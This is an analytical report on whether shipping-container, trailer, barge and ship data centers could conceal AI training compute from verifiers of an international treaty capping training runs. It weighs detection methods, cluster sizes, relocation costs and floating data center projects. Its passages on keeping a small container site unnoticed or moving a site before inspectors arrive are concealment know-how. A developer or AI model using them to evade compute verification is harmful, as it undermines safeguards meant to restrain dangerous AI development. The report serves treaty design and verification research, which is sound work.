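# Containerized, Mobile and Seaborne Data Centers as a Way to Hide AI Compute

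## What a verifier looks for, and how much compute matters

Developers train AI models in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. Training the strongest models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working together. That much hardware is expensive and hard to miss, so several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would restrain AI development by capping the computation used to train any one model. Such an agreement would do little unless the parties could find undeclared facilities, meaning data centers that a party was required to report but didn't.

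Most methods for finding a data center assume that it is a large building that stays in one place, but some existing data centers don't fit that description. Manufacturers sell data centers built into shipping containers, and both Microsoft and the Chinese company Highlander have run servers in sealed steel capsules on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether seabed capsules could host a secret training run on the equivalent of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. It concludes that they are a less likely way to cheat than an underground or disguised site on land, but that the possibility shouldn't be dismissed. The same question arises for containers, barges and ships.

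### Why declared sites are not enough

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. (They use "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.) The treaty would bring all but the smallest groups of AI chips, existing and new, into monitored facilities. They reject the simpler option of tracking only new chips as they leave the factory. Production is growing so fast that existing chips would soon be a small share of the total, but a forbidden training run depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which does not shrink as more chips are made. They think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Voluntary declarations would not be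 enough either, because each power would assume that the other had kept some chips back, and inspectors cannot check what a chip is doing until they know where it is.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three jobs: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, stopping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already unmonitored. They expect the first two to stay manageable even when an agreement has to cover quite small clusters, because inspectors can always shut down a known facility and only a handful of firms can make the chips. Hidden clusters get harder to find as they get smaller, and they expect this third job to fail first. If chip tracking worked perfectly, verifiers would need to search only once, when the agreement began.

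Analysts measure the size of training runs in FLOP and the size of clusters in H100-equivalents. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication, and the standard measure of a training run is the total number it uses. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, which lets analysts add up clusters built from different chips. The draft treaty sets this speed at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware, instead compares chips on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and quicker to process. The choice hardly matters for many chips, but it does for the newest ones.

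### How verifiers find fixed sites

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst can identify in images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better: a large flat-roofed hall, the steel gantries and transformers of a substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with fans several feet across. Analysts can also use repeated images to show that official accounts are wrong. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, a builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of a data center were complete, but images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site showed 35 gas turbines, although the permits covered only 15.

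Both cases started from a known address. The Federation of American Scientists considers this kind of imagery poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, and its study dealt mainly with sites of 50 to 100 megawatts (MW) and up. Epoch AI's researchers find candidates through company announcements, news, databases and social media, then turn to images and permits, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Where they don't know the number of chips, they estimate the power by counting cooling units and fans. That estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the search can miss obscure sites below 100 MW, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. In November 2025 Epoch AI's map covered about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Presumably few owners of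 the other 85% were hiding anything, and the search had not reached them. States can do better with what arms-control treaties call national technical means, which are satellites and other monitoring that a state runs without the consent of the state observed. These include thermal imaging and intercepted signals.

Electricity use can also reveal a data center. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a data center with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. The transmission lines for such a load are visible even in public satellite images, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has secretly turned one into a data center. Utility records can help too, because a data center draws nearly the same power at three in the morning as at noon, which most commercial buildings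 do not. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about this method. At 10 MW, a flat load could equally belong to a paper mill, a chip factory or a cryptocurrency mine, and US officials have identified 137 of those mines, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The method also needs the utility's cooperation, and the utility has no record of electricity that an owner generates on site.

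Paperwork and people can lead to sites that images miss. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, so investigators have only a few companies to start from. According to Epoch AI figures used by Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers can already trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the remaining 4.5 million are probably traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten use that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would also use the records of firms that supply data centers with other specialized components.

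Informants could also expose a large site, since it needs researchers, operators, cooling technicians and equipment vendors, any of whom may talk. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate human intelligence (spies, leaks, whistleblowers, formal interviews) as highly feasible and available within a year. However, a small site has few employees who could talk, and a sales record identifies a buyer but often not a location.

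### Where detection gives out

In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognize data centers in satellite images. His results provide the only concrete figure for how small a site can be before such images fail to reveal it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier detected every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). They equate 10 MW with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents and conclude that detection weakens sharply below that point.

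This is thin evidence. The largest site that the classifier missed had a capacity of 3.2 MW, so the results don't settle whether sites between 3.2 and 10 MW would be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites it caught or how often it raised false alarms. Recognizing a data center in an image of one is also much easier than searching a country for it. They concede that the 10 MW figure rests on a single piece of open research, and that more effort, or methods known only to intelligence agencies, might find smaller sites. Scher and colleagues likewise rate satellites as very useful down to 10,000 H100-equivalents and only somewhat useful at 1,000, but that is a judgment, not a second measurement.

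Cooling equipment is the better reason to believe in a limit near 10 MW. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chiller plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square meters, and a bank of cooling towers looks odd beside a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the owner can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

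All of this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that verifiers cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end of that range difficult to conceal. They reached this view by reasoning about each method, because nobody has published a test against a deliberately hidden site, and they list concealment among the topics their paper under-investigates.

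### What the proposals forbid, and how fast a cluster gets there

Whether a blind spot below 10,000 H100-equivalents matters depends on an agreement's thresholds, and proposals differ widely. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. For further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10^23. They would also require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025) to be in a monitored facility. They set the training thresholds low as a precaution, because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities and a threshold set too high could do enormous harm. Many models near the frontier in 2025 were trained with only slightly more compute than the ban would allow. For example, Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that year, used about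 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare this draft with three other proposals from 2025 that set numerical limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would both require a license from 10^25 FLOP and ban runs only from 10^27. Both also limit the speed of the hardware. *A Narrow Path* would require a license from 10^17 FLOP per second and impose a ban from 10^19, which is 100 and 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10^15 FLOP per second for each H100. *Keep the Future Human* sets each speed limit ten times higher, at 1,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

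The time that a cluster needs to reach a given total follows from one division. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so a reasonable assumption is that they deliver 40% of their rated speed, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each. A thousand of them deliver 4 × 10^17. Dividing 10^24 by that gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. (The draft treaty has 11.7 days for the same case because it assumes full speed.)

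The low end of each power range in the table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure of 1 kilowatt per H100. The high end uses Teague and colleagues' estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW for the chips alone and 150 MW with servers and network. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 130 MW for the same number of chips falls within the range. Cooling requires additional power.

| H100-equivalents | Power with H100s | Power with 2026 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Proposed limit at this size |
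|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16–24 kW | 10 kW | 5 years | 495 years | Largest unmonitored cluster in the draft treaty |
| 100 | 100–150 kW | 60 kW | 289 days | 79 years | License, *A Narrow Path* |
| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | 0.6 MW | 29 days | 8 years | License, *Keep the Future Human* |
| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | 6 MW | 2.9 days | 289 days | Ban, *A Narrow Path* |
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 60 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | Ban, *Keep the Future Human* |

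The blind spot is serious under the strictest proposal, which bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, much smaller than any that Clymer's classifier caught, would exceed that limit in a month. The same cluster would need about 80 years to reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP, so a verifier enforcing that limit could ignore it. Splitting a run among many small sites would complicate both conclusions, as would better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year, so a limit would have to keep falling to cover equally capable models. This is one reason their draft restricts research as well as hardware.

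Newer chips make the verifier's job harder because they do more computing per watt than the usual shorthand of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents implies. Cooling equipment grows with heat, while the treaty limits count operations, so a site with more efficient chips can do more computing without more visible cooling. NVIDIA specifies a 100 MW site built from its Vera Rubin systems as 40,000 processors delivering 160 × 10^18 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is about 162,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 0.6 kilowatts each, and the table's third column is based on this figure. On 8-bit numbers, the same site delivers 700 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 354,000 H100-equivalents at under 0.3 kilowatts each. These are the manufacturer's peak figures, and the 8-bit figure is relevant only if a developer can train in that format. If the visual limit really lies at 10 MW, a site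 just under it could now hold about 16,000 H100-equivalents by the 16-bit figure, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in less than two days and 10^26 in six months.

The largest declared sites are much bigger than anything in the table. In late 2026, Epoch AI ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis first, with 1,246 MW of computing load and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, had 824 MW and 1.019 million, and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, had 1,037 MW and 818,000. That is 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, before cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%, so operating sites don't yet show the savings NVIDIA advertises. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

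Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days if it worked on nothing else. A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have a fifteenth of that capacity. It would match the largest single site of September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since that summer. A developer with only such a site would be far behind if nobody's compute were limited. But if an agreement held everyone else to 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, the site could exceed that limit within days, and it could pass even the 10^27 FLOP ban in under ten months.

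Putting the hardware in a container or a hull doesn't erase the sales records for the chips or stop the people who install them from talking. But it might defeat the other methods, which rely on a known location, a recognizable building or a grid connection. Analysts compared images of the same coordinates in Ajman and Memphis over months, and inspectors need an address to visit. A site that moves has neither fixed coordinates nor an address. Cooling towers give away a small hall on land because few small halls have them, but there is no similar comparison for a ship's deck, a container yard or open water. There might also be no grid connection, and so no substation, transmission lines or utility records to find. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers already produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, about what 100,000 H100s would need.

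## Data centers in shipping containers and on trailers

The simplest way to make a data center movable is to build it into a shipping container. Containers are usually about 6 or 12 meters long, and a truck can pull either size on a semitrailer. Companies sell containerized data centers to customers who want computing capacity quickly or beside a cheap source of power.

### What a module contains

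The *DC45*, a 45-foot (13.7-meter) container from a small vendor, is one of the denser models on sale. It holds nine racks, or server cabinets. The maker allows 150 kilowatts (kW) for each of the eight liquid-cooled racks and 40 kW for the one air-cooled rack, a total of 1.24 megawatts (MW). Each liquid-cooled rack can take a GB300 NVL72, an NVIDIA system with 72 processors, so a full container has 576 processors.

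A brochure from Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, describes the equipment those racks need around them. Transformers lower the incoming voltage to between 400 and 480 volts. The current then passes through switchgear and an uninterruptible power supply and runs along metal bars to the racks. The power supply's batteries can carry the load for about five minutes.

Almost all of that electricity turns into heat. Coolant flows through metal plates on the processors, picks up the heat and passes it to a separate water circuit, which carries it to coolers outdoors. In Vertiv's designs the liquid removes 87% of the heat and air conditioning removes the rest. If the outdoor coolers stop working, tanks of cool water can keep the module running for only about three minutes before it has to shut down. Vertiv also offers smoke detectors that continuously sample the air, and a gas that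 puts out fires without soaking the electronics.

The DC45's maker leaves the customer to connect it to power, water and a network. The equipment behind those connections takes up far more room than the servers. In Vertiv's 1.3 MW design, the server hall covers 74 of the site's estimated 900 or so square meters, and the site estimate excludes the transformers for the incoming supply.

### From 250 kilowatts to more than a megawatt

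Google started building prototypes of container data centers in 2003. Its patent, *Modular data center* (Whitted and Aigner, 2007), covers computers that stay in a shipping container both in transit and in operation. Sun Microsystems announced the first commercial product, Project Blackbox, in 2006. Rackable and IBM were also developing containers by the time Google received its patent, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google Patents Portable Data Centers*.

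Google already had a working site by then. *Google Unveils Its Container Data Center* (Miller, 2009) reports that the company had filled a hangar with 45 containers in 2005, each holding up to 1,160 servers and drawing 250 kW. Google confirmed this only in 2009, four years after the first press reports of containers full of servers in parking garages. A 10 MW container site ran for more than three years without public confirmation. This is weak evidence about whether a site could be hidden under a treaty, because nobody had a duty to declare this one or a mandate to look for it, and it probably stood in a known Google complex in Oregon.

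Microsoft opened a $500 million building near Chicago in 2009 with room for 112 containers. Two years later it installed modules in Virginia that run in rain and snow with no building around them, according to Gauthier's *Microsoft Cloud-Scale Data Center designs*.

Density has risen several times over since then. An early 6-meter model from HP supplied up to 290 kW, according to Mission Critical. Its successor from HPE, the Mod Pod, supplies up to 1.5 MW in 12 meters, according to Computer Weekly's *First HPE datacentre modules set to land at Derbyshire AI site*. The American company Armada rates its Leviathan at up to 1.77 MW. In August 2026 it launched Orion, a 10 MW system that has 2,880 processors in 40 racks and ships as a core of six modules, according to w.media's *Armada targets sovereign AI with 10 MW Orion debut* (2026). These are all makers' figures for what a module can support,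 and customers may install less.

### How many boxes a cluster needs

Makers quote power more often than chip counts, so any estimate of the number of containers has to start from power. At a round 1 kW per H100-equivalent, one DC45 holds about 1,240 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures for the largest operating sites imply 0.8 to 1.3 kW per H100-equivalent, which would put the total between 950 and 1,550.

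Estimates can be checked against an existing machine, the University of Bristol's Isambard-AI. Its second phase has 5,280 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each roughly comparable to an H100, in modules on a converted car park. *Co-design, deployment and operation of a Modular Data Centre* (Alam, Moore and colleagues, 2025) gives the power of the modules and their cooling as 4.59 MW, or 0.87 kW per chip. It lists ten modules: a hall for the liquid-cooled computers, another for storage and networking, a power module, two large coolers, a chiller, three pump units and a store for spare parts.

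The table combines these sources and rounds each entry up. It assumes that the site generates its own electricity and that cooling and other overheads add 20% to the servers' power, the top of the range that the DC45's maker gives. It counts only the units, not the generators and their fuel, which raise problems of their own.

| Type of box | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
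| Computing | 1 | 9 | 81 | 1.24 MW per box, *DC45* |
| Switching and storage | 1 | 7 | 63 | One support rack per computing rack, Vertiv |
| Power distribution and batteries | 1 | 8 | 77 | One per 1.3 MW, Vertiv |
| Coolers and pumps | 2 | 12 | 114 | Six per 5,280 chips, Alam and colleagues |
| Generators | 1 | 5 | 43 | 2.8 MW each, as at Microsoft's Chicago site |
| Total | 6 | 41 | 378 | |

Computing boxes are less than a quarter of the total at the two larger sizes. The switching row is easy to overlook, but Vertiv's 7 MW design for NVIDIA systems has 48 support racks in addition to its 48 computing racks, and the DC45 has room for only one support rack.

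An owner could manage with fewer boxes than the table shows. Isambard-AI has only one power module because its main computers have no backup supply, and its batteries and diesel generator support only critical systems and an orderly shutdown. Scaling up from its ten modules and adding generators gives about 24 boxes for 10,000 H100-equivalents and 230 for 100,000. These estimates count its computer hall as one module, although it arrived in several sections. Chips that need only 0.6 kW per H100-equivalent, as NVIDIA advertises for its 2026 systems, would cut the table's figures by about two-fifths.

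### When a group of boxes becomes a recognizable site

Vertiv's two reference designs need 700 to 800 square meters of land per megawatt. Six boxes for 1,000 H100-equivalents would therefore fit in the space of about three tennis courts. Their coolers would look ordinary, so an analyst would have little reason to examine the site closely.

Isambard-AI, at about 5 MW, is harder to mistake for something else. Besides its modules, it needed a concrete slab, a fence, a water-treatment plant and a separate building for transformers and switchgear. Much of this is clearly visible in an aerial photograph that Alam and colleagues print. They label the photograph, though, so it doesn't show whether an analyst could pick the site out of a region full of car parks and depots. The site's 5 MW also falls in a gap where Joshua Clymer's satellite classifier had no examples.

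A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have 24 to 41 boxes spread over 7,000 to 8,000 square meters, about the size of a football pitch, and a bank of coolers able to reject more than 10 MW of heat. A site this size is within the range of Clymer's classifier, though an open yard of boxes may look different from the sites in its data. A container site probably becomes recognizable somewhere between 5 and 10 MW, or four to nine computing containers plus their supporting equipment. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would almost certainly be recognizable, because its several hundred boxes would cover seven or eight hectares beside a power station of more than 100 MW.

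This estimate applies to containers in the open. Armada designed Orion for installation inside existing structures, and Google kept its containers in a hangar. A roof hides the containers, but their heat still has to leave the building, so the verifier must again look for a building with too much cooling for its size. Containers also give the owner a wider choice of buildings, because a warehouse needs less conversion when the server hall arrives prebuilt.

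### What it costs to keep moving

Armada markets the Leviathan as "fully mobile and relocatable". In Armada's *Unleashing American AI Dominance at the Edge*, this means that an owner can move the unit to wherever electricity is cheap. A megawatt module travels without its coolers and power supply, so it can't compute on the road, and every move stops the training run.

Published installation times range from hours to months. Data Center Knowledge reports that at Microsoft's Chicago site, as few as four workers could slide a 60-ton stack of two containers into place on cushions of compressed air, and that the container was running on the building's power, chilled water and network within eight hours. Gauthier gives a time of one day. Armada reports that it helped an allied defense organization deploy a Triton, one of its smaller models, in six days.

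The larger liquid-cooled systems have taken much longer. Crews craned Isambard-AI's modules into place and sealed them within a couple of days, but the computers arrived in March 2025 and the university didn't expect its first users until July or August. Computer Weekly reports that HPE's modules take seven to eight months to assemble and connect. These were all first installations, and moving a system between two prepared sites should be faster. None of the makers publishes how long it takes to take apart a working training cluster and restart it elsewhere.

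A generous estimate for such a move is two days: eight hours to disconnect, eight on the road, eight to reconnect and a day to test. Armada's figure of six days is more cautious. The table shows how such moves affect a 29-day run, which is how long 1,000 H100-equivalents need to reach the draft treaty's ban threshold.

| Time per move | Moves after every day of computing | Moves after every 7 days | Moves after every 30 days |
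|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 85 days (66% of the time lost) | 37 days (22% lost) | 29 days (finishes before the first move) |
| 6 days | 197 days (85% lost) | 53 days (45% lost) | 29 days (finishes before the first move) |

Commercial satellites can photograph a chosen place about once a day when the sky is clear, and government satellites may do so more often. Moving the module takes two days even on the optimistic estimate, so an owner who tried to leave before each new image would spend two-thirds of the time packing, driving and testing, and some of the images would show the trucks. Weekly moves would take up less time, but satellites would pass over the module about seven times at each stop.

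Moving a data center quickly also leaves more to find, because the owner has to prepare several fixed sites in advance. Microsoft needed only eight hours because the building already had water pipes, cables and chillers in place. Each move of 10,000 H100-equivalents would take 24 to 41 truckloads, unless the owner bought a second set of coolers and generators and left it at the next site.

Moving the module helps only if someone already knows, or is about to learn, where it is. Otherwise, leaving it in place costs less and attracts less attention. The banned run also takes only a month on 1,000 H100-equivalents, which limits the need to move.

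### Moving once, before inspectors arrive

A single move to avoid an inspection makes more sense. If a satellite image or an informant leads a verifier to request an inspection, and the host government has several days to respond, a six-container site could be gone by then. The owner would lose two to six days of computing, and perhaps much more if the new site isn't ready, but would keep the chips.

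Treaty drafters can shorten the notice period for inspections or have satellites watch a suspect site from the moment an inspection is requested. Images of containers leaving just before an inspection would themselves be evidence, and inspectors would still find the slab, the pipes and a power supply far too large for an empty lot. This evidence would not recover the chips, but the verifier would know that there was something to look for and when it left.

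The owner of a declared site could use a related trick, falsely claiming that missing chips were shipped out the week before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes a minimum holding period between receiving chips and sending them on, modeled on a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Chips that arrived recently would then have to be on the premises when inspectors came. The rule would not cover undeclared modules, because it applies only to facilities that inspectors know about.

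### One container among many

The strongest case for concealment is a container that stays in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten find that about 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive exterior, based on Vertiv's SmartMod, a module from 2018. Its two to six indoor cooling units release their heat through outdoor condensers, which look much like the packaged air conditioners that 43% of commercial buildings in the United States have. The load of about 100 kW doesn't distinguish the container either, because millions of American businesses have a similar one.

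Current products are consistent with that figure. Delta Electronics sells an AI module in a standard container with up to 60 kW of computing capacity, according to Computex's *AI Containerized Data Center* (2026). A similar container can hold 1,000 or more H100-equivalents, but only with a set of large coolers next to it.

Whether a containerized data center has "no distinctive exterior" depends partly on its surroundings. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the condensers with equipment on buildings, where nobody would notice them. A lone container with condensers and a heavy power cable would have to pass for something else, such as a telephone exchange or a cold store. In a freight yard, it would stay put while other containers came and went, and it would draw many times the power of a refrigerated container. These clues could help someone already looking at that yard, but they wouldn't help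 much in a search of a whole country.

One such container would break the draft treaty's limit on unmonitored clusters, but it would need more than nine months to complete a banned training run. Ten containers would take a month, if the owner could make them work as a single cluster despite the distance between them.

Sensors near a suspect container could detect vibration from its compressors and fans, noise, or electromagnetic emissions from its computers. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these as ways to confirm a suspicion, since someone has to place the sensors nearby first. The security around a container might reveal it sooner. A hundred H100s cost some $3 million at 2025 prices, and few owners would protect them with only a padlock. Isambard-AI has a secure cage, cameras and biometric locks, and its builders had to redesign parts of the security to meet insurance requirements.

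Records of the chips matter more than anything visible on the container. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that verifiers should track chips from the factory through each resale instead of searching for buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise expects chip custody records and whistleblower programs to keep working when a developer splits its computing among small clusters. Whistleblower programs are somewhat weaker for containers, because so few people are needed to run them. A site in Derbyshire, England, with five HPE modules and up to 7.5 MW, would employ six people full-time and two part-time, according to its planning application.

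Module makers also have records, and for now their customer lists are short. HPE told Computer Weekly that it had supplied about ten projects, with one to six modules each. But in May 2026 Armada announced plans for an Arizona factory of up to 400,000 square feet (37,000 square meters) that would produce megawatt modules continuously. If such factories succeed, verifiers will have many more legitimate containers to rule out.

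## Data centers on barges and ships

On land, an analyst can recognize a containerized site by its coolers and generators. A floating data center can do without the coolers, because pumps can move its heat into the river or sea. The owner can also tow it to another berth with much of its equipment on board. More than ten companies are developing floating data centers, and one such data center, in Stockton, California, has served customers since 2021. But no large one was operating in early December 2026, according to Mediasat's *Samsung aims to build the world’s first large floating data center* (2026).

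### How the Stockton barge works

Nautilus Data Technologies, an American company, built its data center on a flat-deck barge that used to carry rock and gravel. The California State Lands Commission's *Staff Report C50* (2018), which recommended the lease for the site, describes a fully enclosed box 70 meters long, 17 meters wide and 11 meters tall. The company's *Stockton 1 Data Center* lists four server halls with a combined capacity of 6.5 MW and up to 55 kW per rack. The barge could power about 6,500 H100-equivalents at 1 kW each. They would perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's ban threshold, in four and a half days.

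The servers are on the barge, but much of the data center is on land. A dedicated line rated at 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW) supplies the barge with electricity from a substation on the shore. The 2018 plan also put the backup generators on land, on a concrete pad that replaced a parking lot. Data Center Dynamics reports that two aluminum trusses of about 11 tonnes each carry cables to the barge. Two separate fiber routes connect it to outside networks. Mooring lines hold the barge to the shore and to two steel piles in the riverbed, each 1.2 meters thick. Staff board by a gangway.

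The cooling system has two separate water circuits. In the first, pumps draw river water through fish screens, pass it through heat exchangers and return it to the river. The second is a closed loop that carries heat from the racks to the exchangers. Nautilus keeps this loop below atmospheric pressure so that a leak would suck air in instead of spraying water on the servers.

Eight pumps can move up to 12,000 gallons (45,000 liters) of river water a minute. The commission expected the water to return at most 4°F (2.2°C) warmer. At that flow and temperature rise, the water carries away about 7 MW of heat, which is consistent with the barge's full load. The site has no chillers or cooling towers.

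Nautilus has since turned to selling cooling equipment to other data centers. It put the barge up for sale in November 2024, according to Baxtel's *Nautilus Stockton*. The asking price was $45 million, and tenants were leasing 86% of the capacity, Data Center Dynamics reports. The barge apparently hasn't found a buyer. It was still operating at the start of 2026, and Nautilus's website still offered space on it in September. The other barges that Nautilus planned are now only concepts.

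### Where the electricity comes from

Most planned floating data centers would also depend on the shore. Samsung Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, has nearly finished the basic design of a data center for a riverbank in Texas, with two 50 MW units connected to the local grid. It prefers sheltered inland waterways to the open coast because of hurricanes. PortNews' *Samsung Heavy targets world-first 100 MW floating data centre in Texas* reports that a construction contract still depends on Samsung's partner, the developer Mousterian, signing a lease with a large American cloud company.

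Two Japanese groups have also chosen ports. Hitachi and the shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines plan to convert retired ships into data centers that would stay moored and use communication links on land, according to Maruccia's *Hitachi and MOL plan to turn retired ships into floating data centers*. A group led by the shipping company NYK wants to moor data centers at existing quays and move farther out later. According to MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026), the group still sees difficulties offshore with getting people on board, providing fast communications and supplying power independently.

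Other moored designs would generate their own electricity, on the same hull or on a vessel alongside. Mitsui's second project of this kind, with Kinetics, an offshoot of the Turkish company Karpowership, would convert a 120-meter ship into a data center of 20 to 73 MW, gCaptain reports. Its electricity could come from a powership (a vessel that carries a power station), the grid, solar farms on land or offshore wind. Seatrium, a Singaporean engineering company, has designed a 30 MW barge with six 5 MW modules and no engine to move it. The trade magazine Offshore describes the barge as self-powered, although it would be moored to a jetty. Samsung's standard 50 MW design also has its own power plant, according to the American classification society ABS (2026), though the Texas units would use the grid.

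In MarineLink's *Floating Data Centers*, Mike Complita of Elliott Bay Design Group, the naval architects who worked on the Stockton barge, says that on-board generators, fuel, exhaust systems and spares can need more space than the data center itself. Most inquiries his firm receives are for 50 to 80 MW, far more than most ships use to operate, and the generators need regular fuel deliveries. He expects the larger sites to consist of several barges working together.

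A few designs have no cable to shore. Panthalassa, a startup in Oregon, builds steel buoys that turn wave motion into electricity for chips on board. Its newest model, Ocean 3, is 170 feet (52 meters) long and 25 feet (8 meters) wide, according to Hindustan Times' *A Wave-Powered Data Center Will Soon Be Bobbing Around in the Pacific*. After launch, the buoy flips upright. Waves push seawater up a pipe into a pressurized reservoir near the top, and the water spins a turbine as it leaves. The hull's shape turns some of the waves' motion into forward movement, so the buoy can steer itself without an engine or an anchor. It sends its results ashore by satellite.

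The Scottish company Mocean Energy would power its Blue Core floats with waves, sunlight and batteries. The floats would also use satellite links, but would be moored. Both companies' designs are mainly for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. A satellite link can carry the requests and answers, but training on many machines requires the machines to exchange far more data.

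### What has been built and what is only planned

The table's last column shows how many units it would take to supply 150 MW, the upper estimate for the servers and network of 100,000 H100s. These counts assume that every unit delivers its full rated power to the computers.

| Project | Size of one unit | Power source | Status in late 2026 | Units for 150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nautilus, Stockton | 6.5 MW | Grid | Operating since 2021; for sale since November 2024 | 24 |
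| NYK group, Yokohama | One small installation | Solar and batteries | Demonstration since March 2026 | – |
| Mitsui and Kinetics | 20–73 MW | Powership, grid, solar or wind | Agreement in 2025; operation planned for 2027 | 3–8 |
| Mitsui and Hitachi | Up to 54,000 m² of floor | Shore or a power vessel | Agreement in March 2026; operation in 2027 at the earliest | – |
| Samsung, Texas | 50 MW (two planned) | Grid | Basic design nearly finished; no construction contract | 3 |
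| Samsung, standard design | 50 MW | Own generators | Approval in principle in May 2026; detailed review agreed in August | 3 |
| Samsung, large design | 200 MW | Not announced | Approval in principle in August 2026 | 1 |
| Seatrium | 30 MW | Own generators | Approval in principle in July 2026 | 5 |
| Panthalassa, Ocean 3 | 30 kW | Waves | Built; final checks before launch in December 2026 | 5,000 |
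| Panthalassa, Ocean 4 | 200 kW | Waves | Planned for 2027 | 750 |
| Mocean, Blue Core | 0.5–1 MW | Waves, solar and batteries | Concept; commercial use from 2030 | 150–300 |

Another South Korean shipbuilder, Hanwha Ocean, has shown a design for a 60 MW floating data center. Atomarine's *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure* advertises 75 to 100 MW barges beside a gas-fired power vessel, shown so far only in computer renderings. *Floating data center would provide water and electricity to 32,000 homes* (Uko, 2026) describes the Kraaken, a planned 100 MW ship that would combine a data center, a power station and a desalination plant.

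Only the Stockton and Yokohama installations are known to be running. At Yokohama, the NYK group put a containerized data center on a floating pier of 25 by 80 meters to test how well it withstands salt and vibration, according to PortNews' *NYK-led group develops port-based floating data centre*. The group plans to continue the test until March 2027. Solar panels covering the whole pier would probably average only 50 or 60 kW over a year.

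Several other projects have an approval in principle, which is a classification society's finding that a concept is feasible. Classification societies check ships against technical rules, and insurers and lenders rely on their findings. For Seatrium's barge, Bureau Veritas (2026) reviewed the general layout, cooling water flow, preliminary stability, marine systems and main safety questions. Its approval is good evidence that no basic engineering problem rules out a 30 MW barge, but it doesn't show that Seatrium has a customer, financing or a construction contract, or that a large cluster would train models reliably on board.

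In August, ABS (2026) agreed to review Samsung's 50 MW design against the society's full rules and international shipping regulations, the next stage after approval in principle. The 200 MW design, the largest in the table, received its approval in principle in the same announcement.

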